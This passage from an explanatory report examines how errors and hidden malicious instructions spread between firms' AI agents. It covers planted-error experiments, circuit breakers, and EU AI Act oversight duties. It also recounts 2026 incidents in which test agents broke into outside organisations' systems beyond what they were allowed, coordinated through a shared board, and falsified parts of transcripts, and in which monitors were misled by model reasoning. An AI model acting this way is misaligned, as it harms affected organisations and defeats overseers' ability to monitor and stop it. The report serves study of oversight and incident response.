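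Some agents will also reject the error. If each recipient accepts it and passes it on with probability p, an affected agent affects 2p others on average, and the error dies out when p is below one half. At p = 0.6 the error still grows, but it causes about 31 actions on average in ten minutes instead of 2,046.

### How errors cross company lines

Errors pass between firms most easily when they look like ordinary results. A human colleague might question a dubious figure, but an LLM agent typically accepts it as a valid premise for its own work, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid et al., 2025). The paper cites a study by Barrak of a system in which one agent made a plan, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the largest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction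 of the earlier errors. The recruiting firm's agent is in a worse position to correct errors because it can't see its supplier's records.

Malicious instructions can spread between firms the same way errors do. If a document contains a hidden command, an agent may copy the command into its own message, and the next firm's agent may treat the command as part of the job. The command now comes from a known business partner, so it looks more trustworthy than it did in the document.

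Two firms' agents can also fail together without exchanging messages if they run on the same model or on models with similar training. Kim and others, cited by Reid and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that when two were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A second opinion is therefore less valuable than it seems. If the employer pays another screening firm to repeat a check, and both agents confuse the same two women, their agreement will look like confirmation. A model provider's faulty update could also affect many firms at once, and cutting the links between their agents wouldn't help.

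Retries multiply work even when nobody has made a wrong judgement. Suppose the records service is failing, and every agent in the hiring chain tries a request three times before giving up. For one search, the hiring agent sends three requests to the recruiting agent, the recruiting agent sends nine to the screening agent, and the screening agent sends 27 to the records service when it is least able to handle them.

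Agents can also treat each other's decisions as evidence. If the recruiting firm's agent lowers a candidate's ranking whenever an employer rejects her, one false report can lead to a rejection, then a lower ranking, then more rejections that seem to confirm the first.

### Experiments with planted errors

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how a planted error spreads through groups of language-model agents built with six popular software frameworks. They gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved, and counted an agent as infected if it repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up infected, even in some groups where one agent was assigned to review the others' work.

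The set-up made the error more likely to spread, because the notice was in the first agent's system instructions, which models tend to treat as authoritative. In a separate test, Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages. Plainly worded claims usually did not reach the final result, but claims worded to sound authoritative reached it in more than three-quarters of runs in five of the frameworks.

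In the two frameworks where one agent directs the rest, an error planted in the directing agent infected the whole group, while one planted in a worker produced infection rates of 9.7% and 15.9%. A recruiting firm that serves many employers and uses several suppliers is closer to the directing agent's position. The group had produced one round of contaminated work by the second step and 3.9 rounds by the sixth, so later correction left more to clean up.

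Xie and colleagues also derived a condition for early growth, which resembles the one-half threshold in the branching model:

βρ > δ

Here β is the chance that one exposure infects an agent, δ is the rate at which agents drop the error, and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix that records who sends messages to whom. If messages flow only one way, ρ is zero, so the condition depends on loops. An error can still travel to the end of a one-way chain, but it can't come back around to reinfect earlier agents. In the layered chain that Xie and colleagues tested, the fitted β was 0.92. In a mesh, where each agent receives messages from many others, it was only 0.37, but repeated exposure still brought the infection to 98%.

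In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that an error did much less damage when it was given to one agent than when it was in input that agents shared. They ran three Qwen models in six workflows, including a simple sequence, a vote and a debate, on questions that required facts from several documents. An error given to one agent lowered the share of correct answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared input got the error. The largest model was the most accurate when no error was introduced, but it still lost 21 to 33 points, depending on the workflow, when the error was in the shared input.

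These results suggest that firms should worry more about a source they all rely on, such as one court database, than about one bad agent in the chain. They don't contradict the results of Xie and colleagues, who counted how many agents adopted a claim rather than how many final answers were wrong.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) cites error-amplification factors of 17.2 for agents that work independently and 4.4 for agents under a central coordinator. In the paper's own simplified model, where errors are independent, n agents can multiply the failure rate by at most n, so a factor of 17.2 would require at least 18 agents. The factor also may not mean 17 times as many mistakes, because *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) defines one amplification factor as a ratio of error rates and another as the extra computing work that coordination failures cause.

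None of these studies measured how errors spread between separately governed firms. Xie et al. and Yu et al. set up every agent in their experiments and could read the messages between them. The chains of agents in experiments also tend to be short. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), which follows false claims from agent to agent, uses two or three agents in its baseline runs and up to seven in longer ones. Errors might spread less between real firms, which may use different models and have a financial reason to check a supplier's work. Or they might spread further, because nobody can see the whole path.

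The remedies from these experiments need the messages going into and out of the agents, and no firm in the hiring chain has all of those. Xie and colleagues built a checking layer that intercepts every message, splits it into separate claims and blocks those that contradict claims it has already confirmed. It kept the error out of the final result in at least 89% of runs. Yu and colleagues' method found the faulty agent in 77% of tests, compared with 43% for a method that picked the agent with the largest local change.

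### Five seconds in 2010, 45 minutes in 2012

In financial markets, separate companies' software has long interacted faster than people can follow. On 6 May 2010, a US mutual-fund group used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price, so it sold more when other firms traded more. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Some of the firms that bought them sold shares at the same time, which spread the selling pressure to the stock market.

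At 2:45:28 p.m. the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's software paused trading in these futures for five seconds. Prices stabilised when trading resumed and soon began to recover, according to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, explains that traders can enter, change and cancel orders during such a pause but no trades take place, and that trading restarts with an auction. The exchange had set the trigger in advance, so nobody had to notice the fall or decide to halt the market.

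CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving traders time to provide the missing orders. The timing fits that account, but CME has an interest in praising its own safeguard, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well, but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news.

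The pause also didn't protect every other market. Some individual shares and funds still had few buyers afterwards. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' 2:40 prices.

Knight Capital, a US broker, had no automatic stop on its order router on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who had not copied new software to one of eight servers. That server activated an old function that no longer tracked when an order had been filled, so it kept sending more orders. Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders, and eventually lost more than $460 million. Each minute of delay added an average of about 89,000 trades and $10 million in losses.

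Staff were present throughout. Before the market opened, an internal system had sent 97 e-mails that mentioned the error, but Knight hadn't designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring tool didn't display the limits, lagged at busy times and couldn't stop orders. The system kept trading while engineers looked for the cause. One attempted fix removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which spread the fault to them.

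Knight's staff met three of the four requirements for an effective intervention. They could see the positions, and they had the authority and the means to disconnect the router. But they didn't understand what was going wrong, and the firm had no procedure for when to disconnect a system in that situation. The hiring chain would be harder to stop because its systems belong to several companies, whereas Knight owned all eight servers.

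A simple comparison of the orders entering and leaving Knight's router could have revealed the fault almost immediately. Knight had automatic shutdowns elsewhere, for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

### Automatic brakes

Rate and spending limits reduce r in the exposure formula. If the recruiting firm lets its agent drop at most ten candidates an hour without approval, at most ten people can lose their place during an hour's delay, however many false reports arrive. Limits have to cover total activity, because forty callers that each stay below ten requests a minute can still send a supplier almost 400 requests a minute. Knight had position limits for some trading groups, but they didn't count outstanding orders, and no firm-wide limit could block new orders.

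Delaying an irreversible step can give people enough time to stop it, even if they react no faster. In the faulty-update example, people needed an hour to react. If every rejection email is held for two hours, none caused by the false reports will have gone out when the agent stops, but somebody must also delete the waiting emails. Reid and colleagues similarly recommend a cancellation window, with saved checkpoints that a long task can return to. The delay also holds up every correct decision, which is acceptable for a rejection letter but not for blocking a stolen payment card.

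A circuit breaker halts or slows activity when a measurement passes a set limit. Exchanges still use them, and Interactive Brokers describes several automatic pauses in share-index futures on 9 April 2025, after an announcement about tariffs. The screening firm could count convictions in each batch of 100 checks, where it normally expects two. With a limit of five, the faulty update would trigger a halt after about 50 checks, or 12 minutes. But about one normal batch in twenty would also reach five by chance, causing a false alarm roughly every eight hours. A limit of ten would almost never cause a false alarm, but the fault would continue for about 25 minutes.

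No such limit would have helped the woman in the original example, because one mistaken identity doesn't noticeably change the number of convictions. Catching a single error like this requires checking the individual case, since circuit breakers only catch many errors at once.

### Stranded tasks, known thresholds and early rushes

A halt can hurt firms that did nothing wrong. When the screening firm stops its agent, dozens of recruiting firms have tasks left unfinished. Their agents may keep retrying or, as after a half-finished cancellation, drop candidates whose reports are missing. The screening firm can limit the damage by refusing new tasks while it finishes or holds the old ones, and by telling callers when to ask again. The firms have to agree on this message beforehand, because A2A has no task state for "halted by a safety limit". A partial halt also requires knowing which work is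 still safe. Knight's engineers guessed wrong about that, so a short, complete halt is probably better when nobody is sure which work is safe.

Anyone who knows a threshold can stay just below it. An agent limited to 100 court files an hour can open 99, or spread its requests over several accounts. An attacker could also trip a breaker deliberately to put a competitor out of action. Counting by company rather than by account makes both evasion and sabotage harder. A firm can also keep the exact trigger secret, although honest partners then can't plan around it. Even a limit that someone evades this way can prevent most of the harm, since an agent without one could open thousands of files in the same hour.

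A predictable halt may also cause a rush. Traders who expect a market to close have a reason to sell first, and agents that share a supplier's hourly quota could all send their work early, before the quota runs out. The 2010 pause is weak evidence on whether this happens, because missing five seconds of trading would have cost most traders little. Giving each caller its own quota removes much of the reason to hurry. A brake can also work in stages, with a short automatic pause first and, if the measurement passes the limit again, a longer halt that gives a person time to decide what to do next.

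### What is left for people to do

People can't review every action at these speeds. If comparing a report with the court record takes three minutes, one reviewer can handle 20 an hour, and the screening firm's 240 checks an hour would need twelve reviewers on duty. A single reviewer trying to keep up would have 15 seconds for each report and would soon be approving them unread. Reid and colleagues call this "oversight saturation" and list it among the governance failures that fast agents make possible.

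Reviewers have much less work if they check only the rare reports with serious consequences. At the normal rate, about five reports an hour contain a conviction, which take 15 minutes to review. The faulty update would raise that to 24 reports, or 72 minutes of work an hour, so the reviewer would fall behind. If reports have to wait for approval, the backlog doesn't harm candidates' records, and it alerts the firm to the problem early. That protection is lost if reports go out automatically when nobody answers, because some would then go out unreviewed while the update is causing errors.

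People also have to set the limits, and they do this best before anything goes wrong. Managers can spend weeks choosing a threshold from past data and testing whether the brake works, but they may have only minutes once an agent is misbehaving. They can also give junior staff permission in advance to stop an agent without first explaining the fault. A rule like this would have let someone at Knight disconnect the router when the account passed its limit.

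Human judgement is better suited to restarting agents, because stopped agents do no new damage while people investigate. In the faulty-update example, the screening firm would have to repair its agent, find every report issued since the update and send corrections. Each recruiting firm would then have to find the candidates its agent had dropped. It would also have to delete the false reports from its database before restarting its agent, or the agent would reject the same people again.

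## Who noticed and who stopped the cross-company incidents of 2026

The faulty update at the screening firm is an invented example, but in 2026 AI developers disclosed several real cases of agents acting on another organisation's systems without permission. Most happened during cybersecurity tests, where developers switch off some safeguards to measure what a model can do.

The 2026 incidents are evidence of how long companies took to notice an agent that had crossed from one firm into another, find out whose it was and tell each other. They don't show how often delegated chains fail, because none of them was an agreed delegation between firms. Hugging Face, for instance, had not accepted a task from OpenAI's agents.

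The dates for the Hugging Face attack come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The dates for the incidents involving Anthropic's models come from the company's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a later alignment assessment. Cells without an established answer are empty.

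| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the operator knew | When the affected party was told | Who stopped it, and how long that took |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6; outside organisations | January | Anthropic | August | | |
| Claude Opus 4.7; a company with the same name as a fictional target | Between April and July | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | |
| Claude Mythos 5; a harmful package on PyPI, a public software registry | Between April and July | PyPI's security software (the package only) | 24 July | 27 July | PyPI's software removed the package after about an hour |
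| Anthropic research model; an unrelated company | June | Anthropic | 24 July | 27 July | The model itself, late in the run |
| OpenAI agent; Australia's Medicare portal | 18 June | | August | 10 September | |
| OpenAI agents; Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | 20 July | Hugging Face removed the agents from its systems after about two days; OpenAI began stopping the test on 19 July |
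| Claude Mythos 5, tested by the UK AI Security Institute; systems on the live internet | | | By 4 August | | |

### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. The agents had first read internal data early on Saturday 11 July. In its notice of Thursday 16 July, the company said it had detected the attack "earlier this week", so the detection probably came about two days into the attack. Staff closed the weakness, revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the attack to law enforcement. They knew that AI agents had carried it out, but not who ran the agents or which model powered them.

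OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

On 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems. Staff began stopping the test behind it at 17:37, but still saw no connection with Hugging Face. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response to the incident, and its investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

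OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face because its agents went on to attack OpenAI too. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, the two companies might have taken much longer to connect their investigations.

### Earlier warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner but missed or failed to act on the signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert and staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop.

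Agents then overloaded an internal server, which failed on 4 July. Responders found that somebody had taken control of it, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and reported the weakness to the software's developer. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' messages to each other were.

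On 27 June, the staff could see the activity and could have stopped the test, but like Knight Capital's engineers in 2012, they didn't understand what they were looking at. Under OpenAI's new procedure, stopping a test depends less on whether staff understand what is happening. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something. If the people paged can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers.

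Agents can still do a lot in those two half-hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 7,677 agent actions on 11 July, an average of 320 an hour. But the agents took about eleven and a half hours that day to go from reading Hugging Face's internal data to running commands on its servers. A pause within the first hour would probably have prevented much of the damage.

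OpenAI estimates, with hindsight, that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the break-in. Other findings give some reason for caution about this estimate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. Anthropic tested new monitors on its own incidents and found that those reading transcripts afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's written reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. Its live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

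### What ended the Hugging Face attack

It isn't clear how much Hugging Face's response did to end the attack. Wijk and colleagues, investigating for the AI evaluation group METR, counted roughly 1,200 agents on a shared message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators don't know, and the attack wound down afterwards. Hugging Face was removing the agents' access around the same time.

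Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them from running, and it did not begin to do so until six days after the attack. By then, agents in the same series of tests had gained extensive control of OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI took until 23 July to shut down the work it knew was using the research model's family, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. A company that wants to stop every copy of an agent therefore needs an up-to-date list of where the copies are running.

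Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI detected and handled the incident, so the account of its response comes mostly from the company's own report. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their findings, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

### One agent, two responsible firms

Anthropic started reviewing its own cybersecurity tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's public disclosure, and halted them the same day. By the next day it had found three cases. In each, a Claude model had to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's systems, but it broke into a real organisation's systems instead. On 27 July, Anthropic notified the three organisations and Irregular, the outside evaluator that supplied the test environments. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins, and it was still trying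 to contact the third when it published its account on 30 July.

The first search missed a fourth case, from January, which Anthropic found in August while preparing records for METR. Anthropic has since notified everyone affected and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding another case of similar severity.

Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for a person to step in if anyone had been watching, so speed does little to explain these delays. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left the connection open. Either firm could have found the mistake by testing the connection or reading the logs more closely. Anthropic says neither firm knew about the mistake until the July review.

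In a public letter to Anthropic, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked whether anyone at either firm had noticed unusual traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs. He complained that Anthropic's first reply had not addressed this. Before a test begins, two firms ought to settle in their contract who will review the logs, because otherwise each can reasonably assume that the other is doing it.

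Meta and Google also ran tests with Irregular in which two firms shared responsibility for one agent. An evaluator with several clients needs to hear about a fault quickly, because the same mistake could affect another client's test. Anthropic notified Irregular four days after halting its own tests.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was itself testing Anthropic's model and had deliberately given it internet access. The model then took actions online that nobody had authorised. Checking only for an open connection would not have caught this, since the connection was supposed to be open.

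### Relying on the agent to stop

The research model is the only one in the table that stopped by itself, after it identified its target as real. Anthropic first presented this as an encouraging sign. It later reran the model from different points in the record, and the model continued the attack in most reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

In the January case, the model broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. An agent that concludes it can't finish a job properly needs a way to end the job and tell somebody. A2A's "rejected" and "failed" states provide a way to do this, but someone at the calling firm still has to read the reply.

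### Finding the firm behind an agent

Hugging Face published an e-mail address for security reports, so OpenAI knew where to send one. Hugging Face had a much harder time contacting OpenAI because it had no way to look up who was running the agents. Some agents were using leaked credentials that belonged to real users, so the account names identified the wrong people. An agent that breaks in may not present an Agent Card or a token that names it.

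The match between two sets of stolen credentials was a major help in connecting the investigations. If the companies had compared technical evidence on 17 July, they might have made the connection up to three days earlier, provided Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server. A firm that asks a supplier about a breach could routinely send a list of its own server names and accounts and ask whether any appear in the evidence from the attack.

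Hugging Face also lost time because the safety filters of commercial AI models blocked its requests to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, as the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to an open model on its own servers and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

Firms that have agreed to work together can reach each other more easily, but this advantage covers only direct partners. If the screening firm sees the employer's agent misbehaving, it may know only the recruiting firm between them, and the Agent Card has no field for an emergency contact. Each contract in the chain could name a person who can stop the agent at any hour, and require the intermediary to pass on urgent messages or put the firms on either side in touch.

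### When to tell the other side

OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to notify the organisations in its first three cases. OpenAI knew about the Medicare incident in August but did not report it to the Australian government until 10 September, at least ten days later and 84 days after the event. Legally required reports often go to an authority, so firms also need to agree on a deadline for warning each other directly.

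A quick warning will sometimes be incomplete. Anthropic's July account of the Opus 4.7 case mentioned access to several hundred rows of a company's data, and the later assessment added that the model had deleted records. Anthropic also retreated from its early explanation that the models had simply believed they were in a simulation. It said it had made such strong claims based on a preliminary analysis because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. An affected firm can wait for an explanation of the model's reasoning, but to protect itself it needs to know immediately which systems the agent reached, when, and with which credentials.

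The known cases are only those that somebody found and made public. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the investigations. Anthropic began its review because of OpenAI's public announcement. If OpenAI had told only Hugging Face, the organisations that Anthropic's models had broken into might have waited much longer for a warning.

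## Who must oversee the chain under the EU AI Act

When Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests with Irregular, it was unclear which of the two firms should have been reading the network logs. The EU's AI Act reduces this kind of uncertainty for the riskiest uses of AI by giving each firm a legal role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority. For a high-risk system, the provider must build in the means of human oversight, and the deployer must appoint people to carry it out.

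These definitions work fairly well for a company that buys a single product, but in the hiring chain it is debatable which company fills some of the roles.

### Which agents the duties cover

The Act has no separate category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* says the existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent built on another company's model falls under two sets of rules. The model company has duties for the model, and the agent's provider has duties for the whole system if it is high-risk.

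Most AI systems pose limited or no risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has generally required that people dealing with an agent be able to tell it is an AI, but it doesn't require an overseer for an agent that isn't high-risk. The agents that bought television advertising for Pierre Fabre probably aren't high-risk, so much of the publicly described delegation between firms falls outside the oversight duties.

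Recruitment is different because Annex III of the Act lists it as a high-risk use, covering AI that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates candidates. The European Commission's draft examples include a system that runs background checks on applicants, using sources such as employment history, credit data and online information. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* concludes that tools that materially influence access to jobs will generally be high-risk even if a human recruiter makes the final decision. All three agents in the hiring chain are therefore probably high-risk, even though the hiring manager has the final say.

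### When the duties start

The high-risk duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved their start date for recruitment and the other Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties will apply to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, from 2 August 2028. The underlying obligations have not changed, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

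Lawmakers cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems had been published, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updates. The standard on logging and human oversight was still in preparation. The new dates are nevertheless fixed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses, so companies shouldn't count on a second postponement.

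A recruiting agent that reaches the market before 2 December 2027 stays outside the high-risk rules until somebody significantly changes its design. This exemption may not last long, because developers often replace the models and tools behind agents. But it's unclear whether replacing the model counts as a significant design change, and a firm could have an incentive to leave an old agent unchanged.

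### Roles in the hiring chain

The table gives the likeliest roles if each firm built its own agent.

| Party | Probable role | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Provider and deployer of the hiring agent; customer of the recruiting firm | It could also be a deployer of the recruiting agent if it directs how that agent works |
| Recruiting firm | Provider and deployer of the recruiting agent | It would only be the deployer if it used a software company's agent unchanged |
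| Screening firm | Provider and deployer of the screening agent; supplier to the recruiting firm | As for the recruiting firm |
| Model companies | Providers of general-purpose AI models | A model company that sells a finished recruitment agent is also that agent's provider |
| Cloud hosts | Suppliers of a service | A host that sells the agent under its own name is a provider |
| Foundation behind A2A | Probably none | |
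| Candidates | Affected persons | |

The employer's relation to the recruiting agent is the hardest entry to settle. The best official guidance on the word "deployer" is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), which cover a related subject. According to *Label Me This* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Jones Walker, the guidelines describe a deployer as someone who takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how it is used, even without technical control of it. A company that "merely commissions an advertising agency", without deciding whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer. Jones Walker thinks a brand that selects the tools, sets their parameters or directs their use is probably a deployer.

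An employer that phones a recruiting firm and asks for six candidates resembles the agency's client. The resemblance is weaker if the employer's hiring agent contacts the firm's agent directly, because the employer has in effect decided to use AI. However, it has still handed over a goal and left the method to the firm, so an ordinary A2A request probably leaves it a customer. The employer moves closer to being a deployer if it dictates how the recruiting agent ranks people or insists on a particular tool for the background checks.

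An employer that is a customer rather than a deployer of the recruiting agent avoids the deployer's duties, but it also has no claim under the Act to the instructions for use that a provider must give deployers. Those instructions must describe the system's limits and its oversight measures, so an employer that wants to oversee the work without them must rely on whatever its contract provides.

### Who provides a system assembled at run time

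The Act exempts some systems with narrow tasks from its high-risk category. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the recruiting firm could not use this exemption by splitting its work among small agents that each do something trivial, such as comparing two names. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a legal summary, explains that the draft treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The rule also covers agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

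Under this approach, the recruiting agent and the screening agent could together form one high-risk system. That system ought to have a provider, but the draft covers only classification and leaves the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The draft also isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

If the recruiting firm chose the screening firm in advance and connected the two agents, the recruiting firm is the natural provider of the combination, because it had the arrangement set up and sells the result under its own name. The employer is a weaker candidate because, although its agent started the search and supplied the purpose, nobody at the employer designed or knew about the recruiting agent's call to the screening agent.

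The answer is much less clear if the recruiting agent finds the screening firm by itself, by reading Agent Cards an hour before the check. Before a system goes into use, its provider has to write technical documentation, assess whether the system meets the requirements and enter it in an EU database. Nobody can do this for a combination that software puts together and abandons on the same day.

Another reading avoids the problem by giving the combination no provider of its own. Each firm would be responsible only for its own agent, and the Commission's rule would just ensure that every part counts as high-risk. This reading is the easiest to apply, but it leaves nobody responsible for the connection between the agents. In the hiring chain, that connection turns a mistaken report into an automatic rejection.

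### How a firm becomes a provider by accident

Under Article 25(1), a firm that developed nothing can become a provider. This happens if the firm puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, although a contract may then allocate the duties differently. It also happens if the firm substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of a system that is not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) gives everyday examples of a change of purpose, such as using a general-purpose AI tool for a high-risk task, and adds that a firm can also become a provider by creating an agent to sift CVs.

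Suppose the small search firm at the end of the three-hop chain has an Agent Card that offers "public records search" and doesn't mention recruitment. A system's intended purpose depends on what its provider states in the instructions, sales materials and technical documents, and the card would presumably count as one of these statements. Under the European Commission's draft, a provider that presents its system as broadly useful without consistently excluding high-risk uses is taken to intend those that are feasible and foreseeable. The search firm would then be the provider of a high-risk system, perhaps without realising it. Excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service wouldn't help if its other materials promoted them.

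If the search firm rules out recruitment clearly and everywhere, but the screening firm's agent uses the service for a background check anyway, the screening firm may have changed the service's purpose and become its provider. The original provider must normally give the new one information and technical access, but it owes much less if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. So the screening firm could become legally responsible for the design of an agent that it can't inspect. Its own agent would have caused this without any employee knowing, by failing to take account of one line on a card.

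A change of supplier may also count as a substantial modification. This depends on whether the provider planned for the change in its original assessment and whether the change affects the system's compliance or purpose. A recruiting firm can reduce the risk by assessing its agent together with a defined class of suppliers, such as screening firms that compare dates of birth and attach the court record. A new supplier of that kind would be a planned change. If the assessment allowed the agent to hire anyone, it would be too vague for a new supplier to count as planned.

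### Remote agents outside the EU

A firm can't avoid the Act just by running its agent outside the EU. The Act covers any provider that puts its system on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 2(1)(c) extends it to providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output "is used in the Union". If a screening firm in India sends a report to a recruiting firm in Lisbon, and the recruiting firm drops a candidate because of it, the Act almost certainly applies to the screening firm.

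The Act's reach is harder to determine in longer chains. Suppose the recruiting firm is also in India, and only the shortlist reaches an employer in Lisbon. The shortlist is used in the EU, but the background report was used in India, and its only effect in Lisbon was that a candidate's name was missing from the shortlist. The purpose of Article 2(1)(c) favours including the report, since otherwise a firm could escape the Act by adding another step outside Europe.

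The preamble creates another uncertainty. Under Recital 22, the rule should apply to the extent that the output is "intended to be used" in the EU. In standard A2A, the screening firm may not learn which job is at stake, let alone in which country, so it might argue that it did not intend its output to be used in the EU. It would be unwise to rely on this argument, because the wording of the article itself does not require intention.

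Even a clear duty is hard to enforce against a small firm with no office or assets in Europe. A national authority will find it easier to question the employer or the recruiting firm, whichever is in the EU, so both have a reason to find out where their suppliers' agents run before an authority asks.

### Designing for oversight and stopping

Article 14 requires a provider to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure.

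What that stop button must halt depends on what counts as the system. If the recruiting agent is a system on its own, the recruiting firm has to be able to halt only that agent, which it can do. If the system includes the screening agent, the button must also halt an agent on another company's server, where A2A's CancelTask is only a request. The recruiting firm could meet this wider duty only with the screening firm's help.

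The employer's software can still refuse new reports from the screening agent, hold the ones that have arrived and block any rejection based on them. The agent might keep searching court records, but its findings would no longer affect a candidate's chances at this employer. These controls may be close to what Article 14 is meant to achieve in recruitment, where the main harm comes from a decision about a person. They would be inadequate if the screening agent did harm directly, for example by publishing a court file.

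Opacity hinders noticing anomalies more than it hinders stopping the system. The recruiting firm can't solve this through its own design alone, because to spot a mistaken identity it needs the screening firm to provide the dates of birth and the source of the record.

### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) gives the recruiting firm a way to demand that information. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any third party that supplies an AI system, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities and technical access that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Most free and open-source components are exempt, but general-purpose AI models are not.

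If the recruiting firm has regular suppliers, both sides can meet this duty. Their agreement could require the screening firm to attach court records to its reports, confirm cancellations and name a person who can stop the agent at night. Under recital 88, the supplier should help the provider without compromising its own intellectual property or trade secrets.

When an agent chooses a supplier at run time, the two firms' agents would have to make the written agreement themselves in the seconds before the first task, most plausibly by accepting standard terms. A2A has no built-in step for this. Electronic terms may well count as a written agreement, but terms that neither firm has read are unlikely to specify what a particular recruiting firm needs. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary model terms, which would make automatic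 acceptance more credible.

Each agreement also covers only two neighbouring companies in the chain. In recruitment this may be enough to cover every link, since the screening firm provides a high-risk system and so needs its own agreement with the search firm. But a gap can appear when a firm in the middle provides a system that isn't high-risk. For example, the screening firm might hire a translation agent for a Portuguese court file, and the translation firm might pass the file to another company. Because the translation firm's own system isn't high-risk, it isn't clear that anyone must make an agreement with that last company. If its agent translates "acquitted" as "convicted", the candidate is harmed as much as if a high-risk system had made the error.

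### What a deployer must do

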